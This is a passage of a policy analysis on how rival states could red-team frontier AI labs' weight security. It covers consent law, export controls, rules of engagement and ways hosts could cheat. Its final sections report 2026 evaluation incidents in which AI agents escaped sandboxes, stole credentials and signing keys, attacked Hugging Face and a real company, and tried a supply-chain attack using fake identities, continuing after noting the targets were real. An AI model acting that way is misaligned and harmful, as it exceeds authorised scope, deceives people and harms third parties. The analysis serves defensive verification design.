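The UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is more explicit about whose consent counts. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control it or has consent from somebody who is. For other acts, such as installing software, the consent must come from somebody responsible for the computer. A minister has neither role at a private data centre. The Act allows conduct that another "enactment" authorises, but it defines the word as British legislation, so a treaty alone would not count. British intelligence agencies can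 apply for warrants under other statutes, but foreign agencies can't. The Act also applies to an attacker in Beijing if the computer is in Britain.

The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, for reckless or intentional acts that seriously threaten national security or human life. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, reported that the case against two men who hacked London's transport authority was only the second to end in a conviction under that section. The first person convicted worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so working for an intelligence service is not in itself a defence.

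British law may soon change. The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) promise to update the Computer Misuse Act through a National Security Bill and to help security professionals do their work. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* calls for a clear defence for good-faith research, but that defence is meant for vulnerability researchers and threat analysts, not foreign intelligence officers. A separate bill would let ministers designate foreign state bodies that engage in espionage and would make it a crime to belong to a designated body or raise support for it. If ministers designated the agency that supplied the red team, Britain would need an exemption before anyone could safely work with it.

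Chinese law is more severe, but it gives the government more power to grant permission itself. Article 285 of the Criminal Law punishes illegal intrusion into systems used for state affairs, national defence or advanced science and technology, even if the intruder takes nothing. A frontier AI lab could well fall into the last category. China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure explicitly forbid penetration testing unless the national cyberspace and police authorities approve it, or the sector's regulator or the operator authorises it. If a lab counts as critical infrastructure, the state can therefore satisfy this particular rule without the lab's agreement.

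Secrecy law is the bigger obstacle. China's Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, defines espionage to include cyberattacks by foreign spy agencies on critical infrastructure or on bodies that hold secrets. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, lists science and technology among the fields that can contain state secrets. A red team can't know in advance which files it will come across, so the authorities would have to approve the exposure of whole categories of information. The Data Security Law also restricts sending "important data" abroad, and such data might include the team's own notes about the lab's network.

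### People who have not agreed

Large cloud companies let customers test the systems they rent, usually within published rules. That permission does not cover the cloud company's own administrative systems or other customers' data. A capable attacker might well go through the administrative systems, because whoever controls them may be able to reach the lab's machines without having to get past the lab's defences. The cloud company would have to authorise that part of the test, and would need to consider how it might affect other customers.

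Suppliers raise the same problem on a larger scale. A team imitating the SolarWinds operation would have to corrupt a software update that thousands of other organisations might install. The two states could instead have the supplier send a tampered update only to the lab. This would test how the lab copes with a compromised supplier, but not the supplier's own security. European rules on threat-led testing of banks offer a partial model. When a test includes an outside technology provider, the bank must secure the provider's participation, and several banks can test a shared provider together.

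An employer can authorise fake phishing messages to work accounts but can't give permission to break into an employee's home or personal phone, which a real spy would be willing to do. Customers' conversations with a model may also pass through the machines that hold the weights, and privacy and wiretapping laws protect those conversations whatever the lab has agreed to. The safest course is to place the flag where the team can reach it without reading customers' data, although that rules out some realistic routes of attack.

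The states where servers are located also matter, because consent from one state doesn't change the verifier's legal position towards another. The verifier also needs to recheck each state's law before each test, because it may have changed. In July 2026, Sallehuddin and Rahim reported in *Malaysian parliament passes Bill to prosecute complex cyber threats better* that Malaysia was replacing its Computer Crimes Act of 1997, partly to meet its obligations under two cybercrime conventions.

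### Export controls on tools and knowledge

A red team that carries its software across a border may be exporting a controlled item. Since 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate export controls, has covered products for creating, delivering and controlling "intrusion software". The members later exempted some exchanges for reporting flaws and responding to incidents. China is not a member and has its own export control law. American rules allow many exports of such tools without a licence, but this exception mostly doesn't cover government users in China. An American team could keep its tools to itself during a test, but it would probably need a licence if it had to hand them to the host for inspection afterwards.

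What the team learns can also count as an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California counts as exporting it to China. The flag is random data, so it is not controlled technology, but the team may come across chip designs or network plans while trying to reach it. Defence technical data is a bigger problem, because the United States normally refuses to export it to China.

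Governments can write legal exceptions for these tests. American export regulations already have one for equipment for international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors. Other laws may still restrict sharing information. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the British government proposed in October 2026 to limit international sharing under its cyber security bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which would exclude a Chinese team.

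### Who hears about a flaw

Suppose the red team gets in through a previously unknown flaw in a widely used product, such as a firewall. The lab, the manufacturer and everyone else who owns that firewall would want to know about the flaw, but the law of the team's own country may forbid the team to tell some of them.

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect in September 2021. They require a manufacturer to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. They also forbid anyone who finds an unpublished flaw to give it to a foreign organisation or person other than the manufacturer. An American lab that uses a flawed firewall is a foreign organisation and not the manufacturer, so a Chinese team working from Beijing could apparently tell the manufacturer about the flaw but not the lab it had just broken into.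 In 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after one of the company's engineers told the developers of Log4j, a widely used piece of software, about a severe flaw before the ministry heard of it.

The United States leaves more to official discretion. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, a board of agencies decides whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw or keep it for intelligence and other government work. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but it is a policy, not a statute. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023 but did not say how many it kept.

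A testing agreement therefore has to override both systems. It could require the team to tell the lab and the manufacturer about any flaw on the same day, and forbid either government from using the flaw in the meantime, though compliance with that ban would be very hard to check.

### The nearest precedents

Since 2018, US Cyber Command has run "hunt forward" missions, in which its specialists travel to a partner country at its government's invitation and search selected networks for foreign intruders. In 2023 it ran 22 of these missions in 17 countries. They show that states will let a foreign military cyber unit into sensitive networks, but the hosts are friendly and want help against a common adversary. The hosts also give the team access, so it doesn't need to break in. Where the networks belong to the government, the body that invites the team can also consent on the owner's behalf,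 which avoids most of the difficulty of getting permission to test private labs.

Chemical weapons inspectors are a closer political parallel, since they may come from rival states and they enter private factories, although they do not break in. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives them much the same protection from arrest as diplomats, protects their papers and approved equipment, and keeps them immune afterwards for official acts. The inspected state can reject individual inspectors in advance. Red team members would want similar protection, even if they worked remotely from Beijing, because they might later travel to a country that extradites people to the United States. But immunity only prevents arrest or prosecution. It doesn't supply the owner's authorisation or bind countries outside the agreement.

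A case from Iowa shows how easily domestic permission goes wrong. In September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security company Coalfire entered the Dallas County courthouse after midnight. Iowa's state court administration had hired Coalfire to test the building, and the two men carried a letter confirming this. The county sheriff arrested them anyway. The county owned the courthouse, and nobody had told it about the test. The men spent the night in jail on burglary charges, which prosecutors reduced to trespass and dropped in January 2020. Six years later the county agreed to pay them $600,000. The two levels of government were on the same side, and the testers were Americans with a contract. A foreign intelligence officer with a letter from Washington could expect worse treatment from local police.

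### A Chinese team and an American lab

Suppose a Chinese team wants to copy a flag out of an American lab that keeps a second copy of its weights with a cloud company in Britain. Most of the team works from Beijing, but two members travel to California and two to Britain to test the buildings' security. The team would need the following permissions.

| Permission | Who gives it | Why the team needs it |
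|---|---|---|
| Consent to attack the American site | The US government | Without it, the US could treat the test as a hostile operation by China |
| Consent to attack the British site | The UK government | American consent has no effect on Britain's rights |
| Access to the lab's systems and offices | The lab, and any landlord | The US exemption for government agencies does not cover Chinese ones |
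| Access to the British machines | The cloud company and the lab | British law asks who controls access and who is responsible for the computer |
| Access through suppliers | Each supplier the team may attack | The lab cannot consent for them |
| Use of personal phones, accounts or homes | Each employee concerned | An employer's consent covers only work systems |
| Exposure to customers' data | The customers, unless the test design keeps their data out of reach | Privacy and wiretapping laws protect it |
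| Release of controlled or classified information | The responsible US and UK authorities | The team may see it on the way to the flag |
| Export of the team's tools | Chinese export authorities | The tools may leave China during the test |
| Reporting flaws to the lab | Chinese authorities | The 2021 rules allow disclosure abroad only to the manufacturer |
| Visas and immunity from arrest | The US and the UK, by legislation where necessary | Federal, state and local police all need to respect them |

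Any of these parties could delay the test, and asking each one separately would alert so many people that the test would be hard to keep secret. A better approach is to get general permissions years ahead. The host could make it a condition of holding a powerful model that the lab, its cloud companies and its main suppliers accept tests at unannounced times. The written terms of each test could then rely on those permissions, and nobody would have to ask these parties again. Britain would need a similar arrangement, or the lab would have to bring its second copy home.

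Suppose an American team were to attack a Chinese lab that keeps a copy of its weights in Malaysia. The Chinese government could grant most of the permissions needed inside China, and the lab would be in a poor position to refuse. The Americans would worry most about China's secrecy laws, because espionage can carry the death penalty there. Before travelling, they would want written immunity and a list of the secrets they might see. Malaysia and the data centre's operator would each have to consent separately.

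American law would be less of an obstacle for this team. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts the lawfully authorised work of US intelligence agencies, and the Commerce Department could license the tools. Security flaws would be harder to handle, because the agencies would have to agree beforehand to give up any that the team used. If one were in a Chinese product, its manufacturer would have to report it to the Chinese government within two days.

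## Writing the rules of engagement

Once the permissions are in place, the two states still have to agree on the rules of engagement, the written terms that set what the red team may do, to which systems and when, and who can stop it. Financial regulators have the most practice at writing such terms. British regulators have tested banks under the CBEST scheme since 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes the framework for a similar scheme, TIBER-EU. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the most important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests.

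### How regulators test a bank

In both schemes, the bank largely runs the test on itself. It appoints the control group, hires specialists to study its likely attackers, and hires a red team to imitate them. The regulator follows each phase and reviews the main documents.

The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the 2024 guide for participants, recommends a control group of a few senior people at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, so they will hear about any alarm the red team sets off. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) adds that the group should keep colleagues from taking steps that a real attack would require, such as calling the police.

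The bank and the regulator first agree which services matter most, which systems support them, and what flags the red team should try to capture. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed testing rules for DORA, gives the bank six months to produce a scoping document and requires its board to approve it. An outside red team needs at least three people, compared with the 40 assumed in the imaginary lab's claim. The three must include a manager with five years' experience and two testers with two years each.

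In the threat intelligence phase, the specialists collect what an outsider could learn about the bank and work out who would plausibly attack it. They turn this into scenarios, and under the EU rules the bank selects at least three, one of which may involve an invented threat. If the specialists find a serious vulnerability, the CBEST guide requires them to tell the control group immediately. The bank may fix it, and the red team can later act as if it were still open. States could use the same arrangement to report dangerous flaws promptly without ruining the test.

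EU rules require the covert attack to last at least 12 weeks, with at least weekly reports to the control group and the regulator's test managers. If the defenders notice the red team, the control group proposes a way to continue without revealing the test. The red team and defenders continue the test together openly only as a last resort.

Red teams often get stuck, partly because they face tighter legal and time limits than criminals do. The control group may then give them a "leg-up", such as information about the network or access to part of it. The ECB's framework prohibits handing over the flag or switching off security controls. A leg-up lets the team test inner defences it would otherwise never have reached, but a flag captured this way can't refute a claim about attackers with no inside help.

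When the attack ends, the control group tells the defenders what happened. The red team has four weeks to write its report. The defenders write their own, listing which of the attackers' steps they detected, with the supporting log entries. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the two teams replay it together. At the equivalent CBEST meeting, the red team also says what it thinks it could have achieved with more time and resources. The bank then draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the work can take a year or longer.

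| Phase | CBEST | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and scoping | About 6 weeks | Up to 6 months |
| Threat intelligence | About 10 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Attack | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks |
| Closure | About 4 weeks | Joint replay within 10 weeks; repair plan due 8 weeks after the regulator accepts both teams' reports |

A full CBEST test takes 9 to 12 months on average. Neither scheme treats the result as a pass or a fail. The tests are meant to help the bank improve, so a bank that hides its weaknesses mostly harms itself. A host state under a treaty has much more to gain from hiding them.

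### What changes when the tester is a rival

A bank chooses and pays its penetration testers and can stop them, and a regulator can punish misconduct by either side. Two rival states have no regulator above them, but they could appoint a referee from a third country to keep time, hold sealed documents and record disputes. The referee would not need to hack anything or see the lab's secrets, so one should be easier to find than a capable third-country red team.

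In an EU test, the control group approves an attack plan that details each expected route. A rival's team could hardly show the host such a plan, because the host could block every route in it. The verifier could instead give the referee a digital fingerprint of the plan. The referee could not learn the routes from the fingerprint but could use it after the test to check whether anyone had altered the plan. The control group would see only the limits that the team must respect.

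The flag should be a set of dummy weights, made of random numbers in the same format as a real model's weights, with the same access rules and monitoring. If the flag looked unusual, the host could attach a special alarm to it. A thief can round off a model's numbers to save space, so the flag should be only as large as the smallest copy worth stealing.

The referee could check the capture by asking the team for 300 randomly chosen blocks of the file and comparing them with fingerprints the host supplied beforehand. A team missing 1% of the file would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of producing all 300.

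The host will want a list of forbidden systems, which should include the real weights, running training jobs, power and cooling controls, customers' data and anything that belongs to the military. The EU rules already forbid red teams to destroy equipment without authorisation, deliberately interrupt critical services or go outside the agreed systems. The ECB's framework says contracts should also forbid blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees. If a forbidden system lies on the way to the flag, the team could show that it reached the edge of that system, stop there, and receive access on the far side, which the record should count as help.

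Both sides need complete logs, since either may later accuse the other of breaking the rules. To limit what they expose, they could keep their logs private and exchange cryptographic hashes of them every day. In a dispute, each side would disclose only the logs from the hours in question, and the hashes would show whether anyone had edited them.

The host must be able to stop the test at once. In CBEST the control group can order a halt whenever it fears damage, and no state would accept less for its own labs. But the host could misuse this power by stopping the test whenever the red team gets close. The rules could therefore let the host halt the test without explanation, but pause the red team's time limit and require a record of how far the team had got. If halts added up to more than, say, ten days, the official result would be "not completed" instead of a failed attack. The verifier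 should be able to stop its own team too. The governments would still need a line for emergency contact.

EU rules require testers to remove their backdoors and securely delete the passwords they obtained. The host can put little trust in a rival's promise to delete something, because a hidden copy leaves no trace. The host should assume that the verifier kept everything, change all passwords and keys, and rebuild the machines the team entered. If the team worked only on computers that stayed in the host country, it would have more difficulty taking data home but would also have to leave its tools behind.

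Deciding who may hold the findings is harder than in a bank test. CBEST reports reach the regulator without staff names, server names or similar details. Such redaction can't keep the flaws from the verifier here, because its own people discovered them, but the rules can still limit who else sees them. The full report could go only to the lab and the few host officials who oversee repairs. Other members of the agreement would get a one-page statement giving the claim, the dates, the result, any help and any halts. The referee would keep a fingerprint of the report but not the report itself.

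Retests also need deadlines, or the host could put them off indefinitely. DORA requires a test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site. That is much too long for AI labs, which may replace most of their hardware and several generations of models in that time. A yearly test seems more reasonable, with an earlier check of any attack route that worked. Nevo's quarterly schedule would be better still, but 12-week attacks would leave almost no time for repairs between them.

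### The red team as a target

By the middle of a test, the red team's computers may hold passwords for the lab, a map of its network and a working route to its weights. A third state that wanted the weights might find it easier to steal these from the red team than to attack the lab directly.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine a milder version of this problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. It concerns the private organisations that AI companies allow to evaluate their models. After workshops and consultations with 39 experts, they identified two dangers that make all the others worse: somebody may steal the evaluators' credentials, or the evaluators' access may stay open after their work is done. Both dangers get the highest rating where evaluators can reach the computing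 infrastructure, which is roughly the access a red team looking for model weights would have. The accidental exposure of evaluation results also gets that rating.

In one of their examples, Google reported in August 2025 that attackers had stolen access tokens from a chatbot made by the company Salesloft. Many businesses had connected the chatbot to their customer records, so the attackers could use the tokens to copy large amounts of data from those businesses.

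The ratings are based on expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The project, which Google supported, left out evaluations by governments. An intelligence agency probably protects its secrets better than a small evaluation company does, but it also attracts more skilled thieves. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and other attackers soon built one of them into the WannaCry malware, which disrupted British hospitals.

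The report recommends hardware security keys, logs of each session, credentials that expire automatically, a security check of the evaluators before they start, and a duty to report breaches. Most of these measures would suit a red team. Automatic expiry needs a different approach, because a lab can't set an end date for access it doesn't know the team has. The EU rules partly address this with kill switches that stop the team's tools from working outside the agreed systems or after the agreed day. If anyone steals from the red team, the team should have to tell the control group within hours, even though that would probably end the test.

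### Relying on somebody else's test

Each new red team adds to these risks, so it would help if several states could rely on one test. European regulators already do this for banks that operate in several EU countries. The bank's home regulator normally leads the test, and regulators in the other countries have 20 working days to say whether they want to observe or send a test manager of their own. Observers receive the scope document, the summary of results, the repair plan and an attestation.

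Other countries recognise a test on the basis of its attestation. In this document, the lead regulator confirms that the test followed the rules and lists details such as the dates, the functions tested and the documents the regulator examined. The regulator doesn't have to state whether the red team captured any flags. Under the ECB's framework, the test manager can refuse an attestation for foul play, gross negligence or a breach of secrecy, and other countries then won't recognise the test.

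A regulator that accepts another regulator's attestation is relying on that regulator's diligence. That is reasonable within the EU, where regulators follow the same rulebook, share a centre that monitors how each country applies it, and will need each other's attestations again. They also all want banks that can survive an attack. British regulators are a little more guarded. Foreign authorities can join a CBEST test, but the test must still meet CBEST's own minimum criteria.

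Between rivals, an attestation by the host's regulator would just be the host vouching for itself. Recognition could still work for the other members of an agreement. If China tested an American lab and the referee confirmed that both sides had followed the rules, Brazil or India might accept the result without sending their own teams. America's allies might accept it too, since a Chinese team would have had a strong incentive to find a way in.

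### How a host could cheat

A host can improve its result by warning its staff. The European Commission's regulation justifies keeping bank tests secret because security staff who knew about a test would be more alert than usual. The CBEST guide lists several ways a bank might manipulate a test: leaving weak systems out of the scope, informing the security team, altering the final reports, or pressing the testers for a good result. Testers who suspect any of this must tell the regulator.

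In June 2003, guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, defeated mock attackers in all four scenarios of an exercise. Computer simulations had predicted they would lose at least two, and the site's federal manager asked for an investigation. The US Energy Department's inspector general reported in January 2004, in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties*, that two of the guards had seen the simulations shortly beforehand, which made the results unreliable.

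Current and former guards also told the investigators about cheating that went back to the 1980s. They said some guards had known in advance which building, and even which wall, the attackers would target. Managers had swapped in the best-prepared guards for exercises, and guards had tampered with the laser equipment that registers hits so that nobody could "kill" them.

The 2003 cheating came to light because somebody had a prediction to compare the result with. A verifier could do the same by asking independent specialists, before each test, how far they expect the red team to get. If the red team did surprisingly badly against that prediction, the verifier would have reason to examine the logs, though the result alone would not prove that the host cheated.

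The nuclear industry calls these exercises "force-on-force". They can't be a complete surprise, because guards who didn't know about one might shoot the mock attackers, and the plant needs a second set of armed guards to protect it during the exercise. Organisers therefore try to keep the scenario secret rather than the date. Only a few trusted people at the plant know the plan, and controllers follow the participants to enforce the rules.

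Since 2005, US law has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold mock attacks at nuclear power plants at least every three years and to limit conflicts of interest in them. The conflict-of-interest requirement followed a controversy over the security company Wackenhut. In 2004 the industry chose Wackenhut to run the mock attack team, although the company also guarded nearly half of the country's nuclear power plants, as well as Y-12.

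A computer attack puts nobody at risk of being shot, so the verifier can keep the date secret too. It could choose any start date within a year. The host would then have to keep extra guards on all year to be sure of having them during the test, and the verifier would have little reason to object. Planting a flag just before the test would give the date away, so the host should put flags at every site months ahead and leave them there.

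Permanent flags also make it harder for the host to prepare one site specially for the test. The verifier could attack any site on the host's list, so the host would have to prepare all of them or take the risk of leaving the weak ones off.

The hardest leak to prevent is a tip-off to the defenders from the control group, which has to know about the test from the first day so that it can tell the red team from a real intruder. The joint replay offers some protection, because defenders who blocked an attack should be able to point to the alarm or log entry that alerted them. If they repeatedly blocked the right route with no recorded reason, somebody probably told them where to look. A vague warning to be careful this month would leave fewer traces, so the verifier should also compare staffing and response times during the test with those of earlier months.

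### A model timetable

The timetable below applies these rules to the imaginary lab's claim about 40 attackers and 12 weeks. The attack and reporting periods follow the EU rules, and the other intervals are suggestions. The team gets no help in the first 12 weeks, so that the main claim is tested as stated. If the team hasn't captured the flag by then, it has four more weeks to test the companion claim, starting with an ordinary employee's account.

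| When | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months before the testing year | Agree on the claim, the forbidden systems and the proof of capture; appoint a referee | Both governments |
| 3 months before | Declare every site that holds weights and plant flags at all of them | Host, with inspectors checking |
| 3 months before | Propose more team members than the test needs, so that the host can reject some | Verifier |
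| 1 month before | Collect independent predictions of how far the team will get | Referee |
| Secret date in the testing year | Choose the site and deposit a fingerprint of the attack plan | Verifier |
| Day 1 | Tell the control group that the test has begun | Referee |
| Weeks 1–12 | Attack without help; exchange log fingerprints daily; report progress to the referee weekly | Red team and control group |
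| Week 6 | Check for harm to customers and suppliers | Control group and referee |
| End of week 12 | Check any captured flag; if there is none, give the team an employee's account | Referee and control group |
| Weeks 13–16, if needed | Attack from that account; record the result separately | Red team |
| Within 1 week of the attack's end | Tell the defenders; remove the team's tools; change passwords and keys | Control group, red team and lab |
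| Within 4 weeks | Deliver the full report to the lab | Red team |
| Within 10 weeks | Deliver the defenders' report, replay the attack and sign the one-page result | Both teams and the referee |
| Within 18 weeks | Submit a repair plan with deadlines | Lab |
| Within 6 months | Try the successful routes again | Red team |
| Following year | Run a new full test on another secret date | Verifier |

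## Keeping a test from being mistaken for an attack or used as one

Under the timetable, almost no one at the lab knows about the test. For up to 16 weeks, defenders who look hard enough will find a rival state's hackers in their network, and most of the officials they report to won't know that their own government agreed to the test.

### False alarms

The Democratic National Committee (DNC) had a small false alarm of this kind in August 2018. Early one Tuesday, two companies warned its chief security officer, Bob Lord, about a website that imitated the login page of the party's voter database. Lord and the database's contractor concluded that somebody was about to trick Democratic officials into giving up their passwords. The company hosting the site suspended the account, and the DNC contacted the FBI. In a *New York Times* report preserved by News Sniffer, party officials said they had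 feared another attack like Russia's in 2016. By Thursday they had learned that it was a test. *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018) reports that the site belonged to a web contractor whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to test its security.

The contractor had not yet started the phishing, so the alarm came entirely from outsiders: Lookout, a firm that searches the internet for threats, and DigitalOcean, which hosted the site. An AI lab's control group is well placed to catch alarms from the lab's own staff, but outsiders might go straight to the police or the press. Lord thought testers must notify the other relevant parties. For a frontier lab, those could include cloud companies, suppliers and agencies in several countries, and any of them could tell the defenders about the test.

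The DNC's mistake wasted two days and caused it some embarrassment. If a state mistook a rival's test for an attack, the harm could be greater, because investigators would correctly trace the intrusion to the rival's intelligence service. States rarely answer hacking with force, so the likelier results are sanctions, a retaliatory hack or the collapse of the agreement. The danger is greatest if the two states are already in a crisis. The rules could let either government postpone a test for, say, 60 days, although a host might invent a crisis to delay a test.

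The governments could clear up false alarms more easily if each kept a duty officer available at all hours to tell the other whether it was responsible for a suspected intrusion. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange messages about cyber incidents through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already handled arms-control notices around the clock. But such a contact is useful only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

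The host therefore needs a way to confirm the test without the verifier's help. Before the test, the verifier could give the referee a sealed notice stating the dates, the target and the internet addresses the team will use. If an alarm reached the officials who would decide on retaliation, the referee would open the notice for them. The notice would also stop the verifier from claiming that ordinary spying was a test once the host discovers it. The agreement has to limit the number of notices, or the verifier could deposit one for every spying operation. The host could also abuse the system by treating every minor alarm as a crisis to find out whether a test was under way. The referee should therefore record each request.

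### Real intruders and spying under cover of a test

The control group can also mistake a real intruder for the red team. A lab that gets 50 serious alarms a year from real intruders can expect 11 or 12 of them during a 12-week test, so it can't tell its defenders to stand down. On 11 September 2001, American air defence staff were in the middle of a large exercise when they heard about the first hijacking. They quickly found out that it was real by asking the person on the phone, but a control group can't check with an intruder in the same way.

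The red team's software could mark each connection it made with a short code computed from a secret key, the time and the content of the message. To anyone without the key, the code would look like random characters. An outsider could not reuse an old code, and a guess at a 32-bit code would be right about once in four billion tries. The referee would hold a copy of the key, so the control group could send the referee a sample of suspicious traffic and ask whether its code was valid. Some actions, such as a phone call to an employee, have no obvious place for a code. The red team would have to log those for the referee to check.

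A valid marker shows that the traffic came from the red team, but not why the team sent it. The team could copy the flag and also collect intelligence. Verifiers have misused their access before. In 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had eavesdropped on the Iraqi military for three years, using agents and equipment it had placed in the United Nations teams looking for Iraq's banned weapons. The UN agency that ran the inspections reportedly did not know.

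Even an honest red team will make the host nervous, for reasons Buchanan gives in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). A state that wants the option of a damaging cyberattack usually has to break into the target long beforehand, to study it and adapt its tools. States also break into foreign networks for defence, to learn what their rivals are planning, but the same access can be used for attack. The people who wiped computers at Saudi Aramco and Sony needed no more access than a defensive intruder would have had.

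A state that finds an intruder can't tell from the intrusion alone what the intruder wants. Buchanan argues that its leaders will judge this by how much they trust the other state, how important the network is and how threatening they find intrusions in general. If they suspect an imminent attack, they may escalate or strike first. Defense One (2017) applied the argument to American implants (software hidden in Russian networks for later use). Russia would probably see them as offensive and respond with "defensive" measures that threatened the United States.

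Consent removes part of this dilemma, because the host knows who the intruders are and has agreed to one purpose, but the access is still dual-use. A team that can copy a flag from the weight store could probably also delete or alter the weights, and the host has only the verifier's word that it won't keep that access to use in a later crisis.

The host could also create this dilemma by spying on the verifier. An excerpt from Buchanan's book describes how the NSA's defenders asked its hackers for help against a group of Chinese intruders. The hackers got into five computers the group worked from and learned about its new tools and future targets. A host that expects a test has an equally good defensive reason to break into the red team's computers and read the attack plan, but the verifier would see this as an attack on its intelligence service. The agreement should forbid such break-ins,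 although a breach would be hard to prove.

A verifier that kept a copy of a signing key could get back in after a test without leaving any software behind. In July 2026, during hacking tests at OpenAI, AI agents stole the key that a company server used to sign its access passes. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server and used it to make themselves a new administrator pass. They could make more at any time, so they didn't need to keep anything running there. The host therefore has to change its keys after a test as well as rebuild its machines. A forgotten copy of a key could also let in a third party.

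### AI agents that leave the agreed systems

Human testers sometimes exceed their instructions, but a team using AI agents might have to supervise thousands of actions at once. In 2026, several organisations measuring the hacking abilities of AI models found that their agents had attacked outsiders.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It gave them open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Seventeen of them came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs.

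In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A passage from AISI's technical paper, reproduced in Willison (2026), suggests that the agent had mistaken the project for part of the exercise. The agent invented people to vouch for the code and emailed the maintainers under false names. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the malware and warned the project's maintainer. The agent then used a second fake account to discredit him. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

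If a Chinese agency had been running those agents against an American lab, with permission, an American student would have caught Chinese state software attacking an American programmer, and the host's consent would not have covered that attack. China might not have noticed for days. AISI's security team noticed the problem because an agent was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the team then shut everything down within about an hour. But a red team imitating real attackers might use Tor routinely, so Tor traffic would be a poor warning sign. A verifier needs monitoring that checks each connection against the list of agreed targets during the test and blocks any connection to a target not on the list.

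The agents at OpenAI went much further, although OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet. Their task was to exploit software flaws inside isolated environments, which could fetch software packages through an internal server. They found previously unknown flaws in that server, used it to reach the internet and looked for answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of its servers, stole credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They continued even though one agent had reasoned that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and arguably unauthorised, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

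Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an AI system of unknown origin, which the company had reported to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own evaluation only on 20 July, a week after the main intrusion, while investigating a separate alarm. It had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious scanning to the same evaluation, and the on-call team advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over the package server. Staff made repairs and resumed the tests two days later.

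A verifying state in OpenAI's position would have attacked a company that had not agreed to be tested, possibly in a third country, and for a week neither side would have known who was responsible. The state would then have had to decide whether to admit it. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link and the public a day later, but an intelligence service would have much stronger reasons to keep quiet. The agreement should require the verifier to tell every affected state within hours of discovering an accident. To encourage honesty, it could treat a promptly reported accident as grounds for pausing the test and paying compensation, and a concealed one as a serious breach.

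Agents may be most likely to stray when the task is hardest. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. During the incident, the agents set up an unauthorised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to think that no legitimate solution existed, though other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. A very secure lab is hard, perhaps impossible, to break into, so better defences may make AI agents more likely to attack its neighbours. The agents should have an acceptable way to give up. They also need to stop when they succeed. Many of OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the flag because they wrongly believed that the grading software required more.

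Instructions can't be the main safeguard, although clearer ones would probably help, since AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in environments supplied by the red-teaming company Irregular. The instructions said there was no internet access, but by mistake there was. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop.

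*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran AISI's challenge in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. It isn't clear that newer models are safer. The most recent of the three models in Anthropic's review stopped once it realised that its target was real, but AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than its predecessors.

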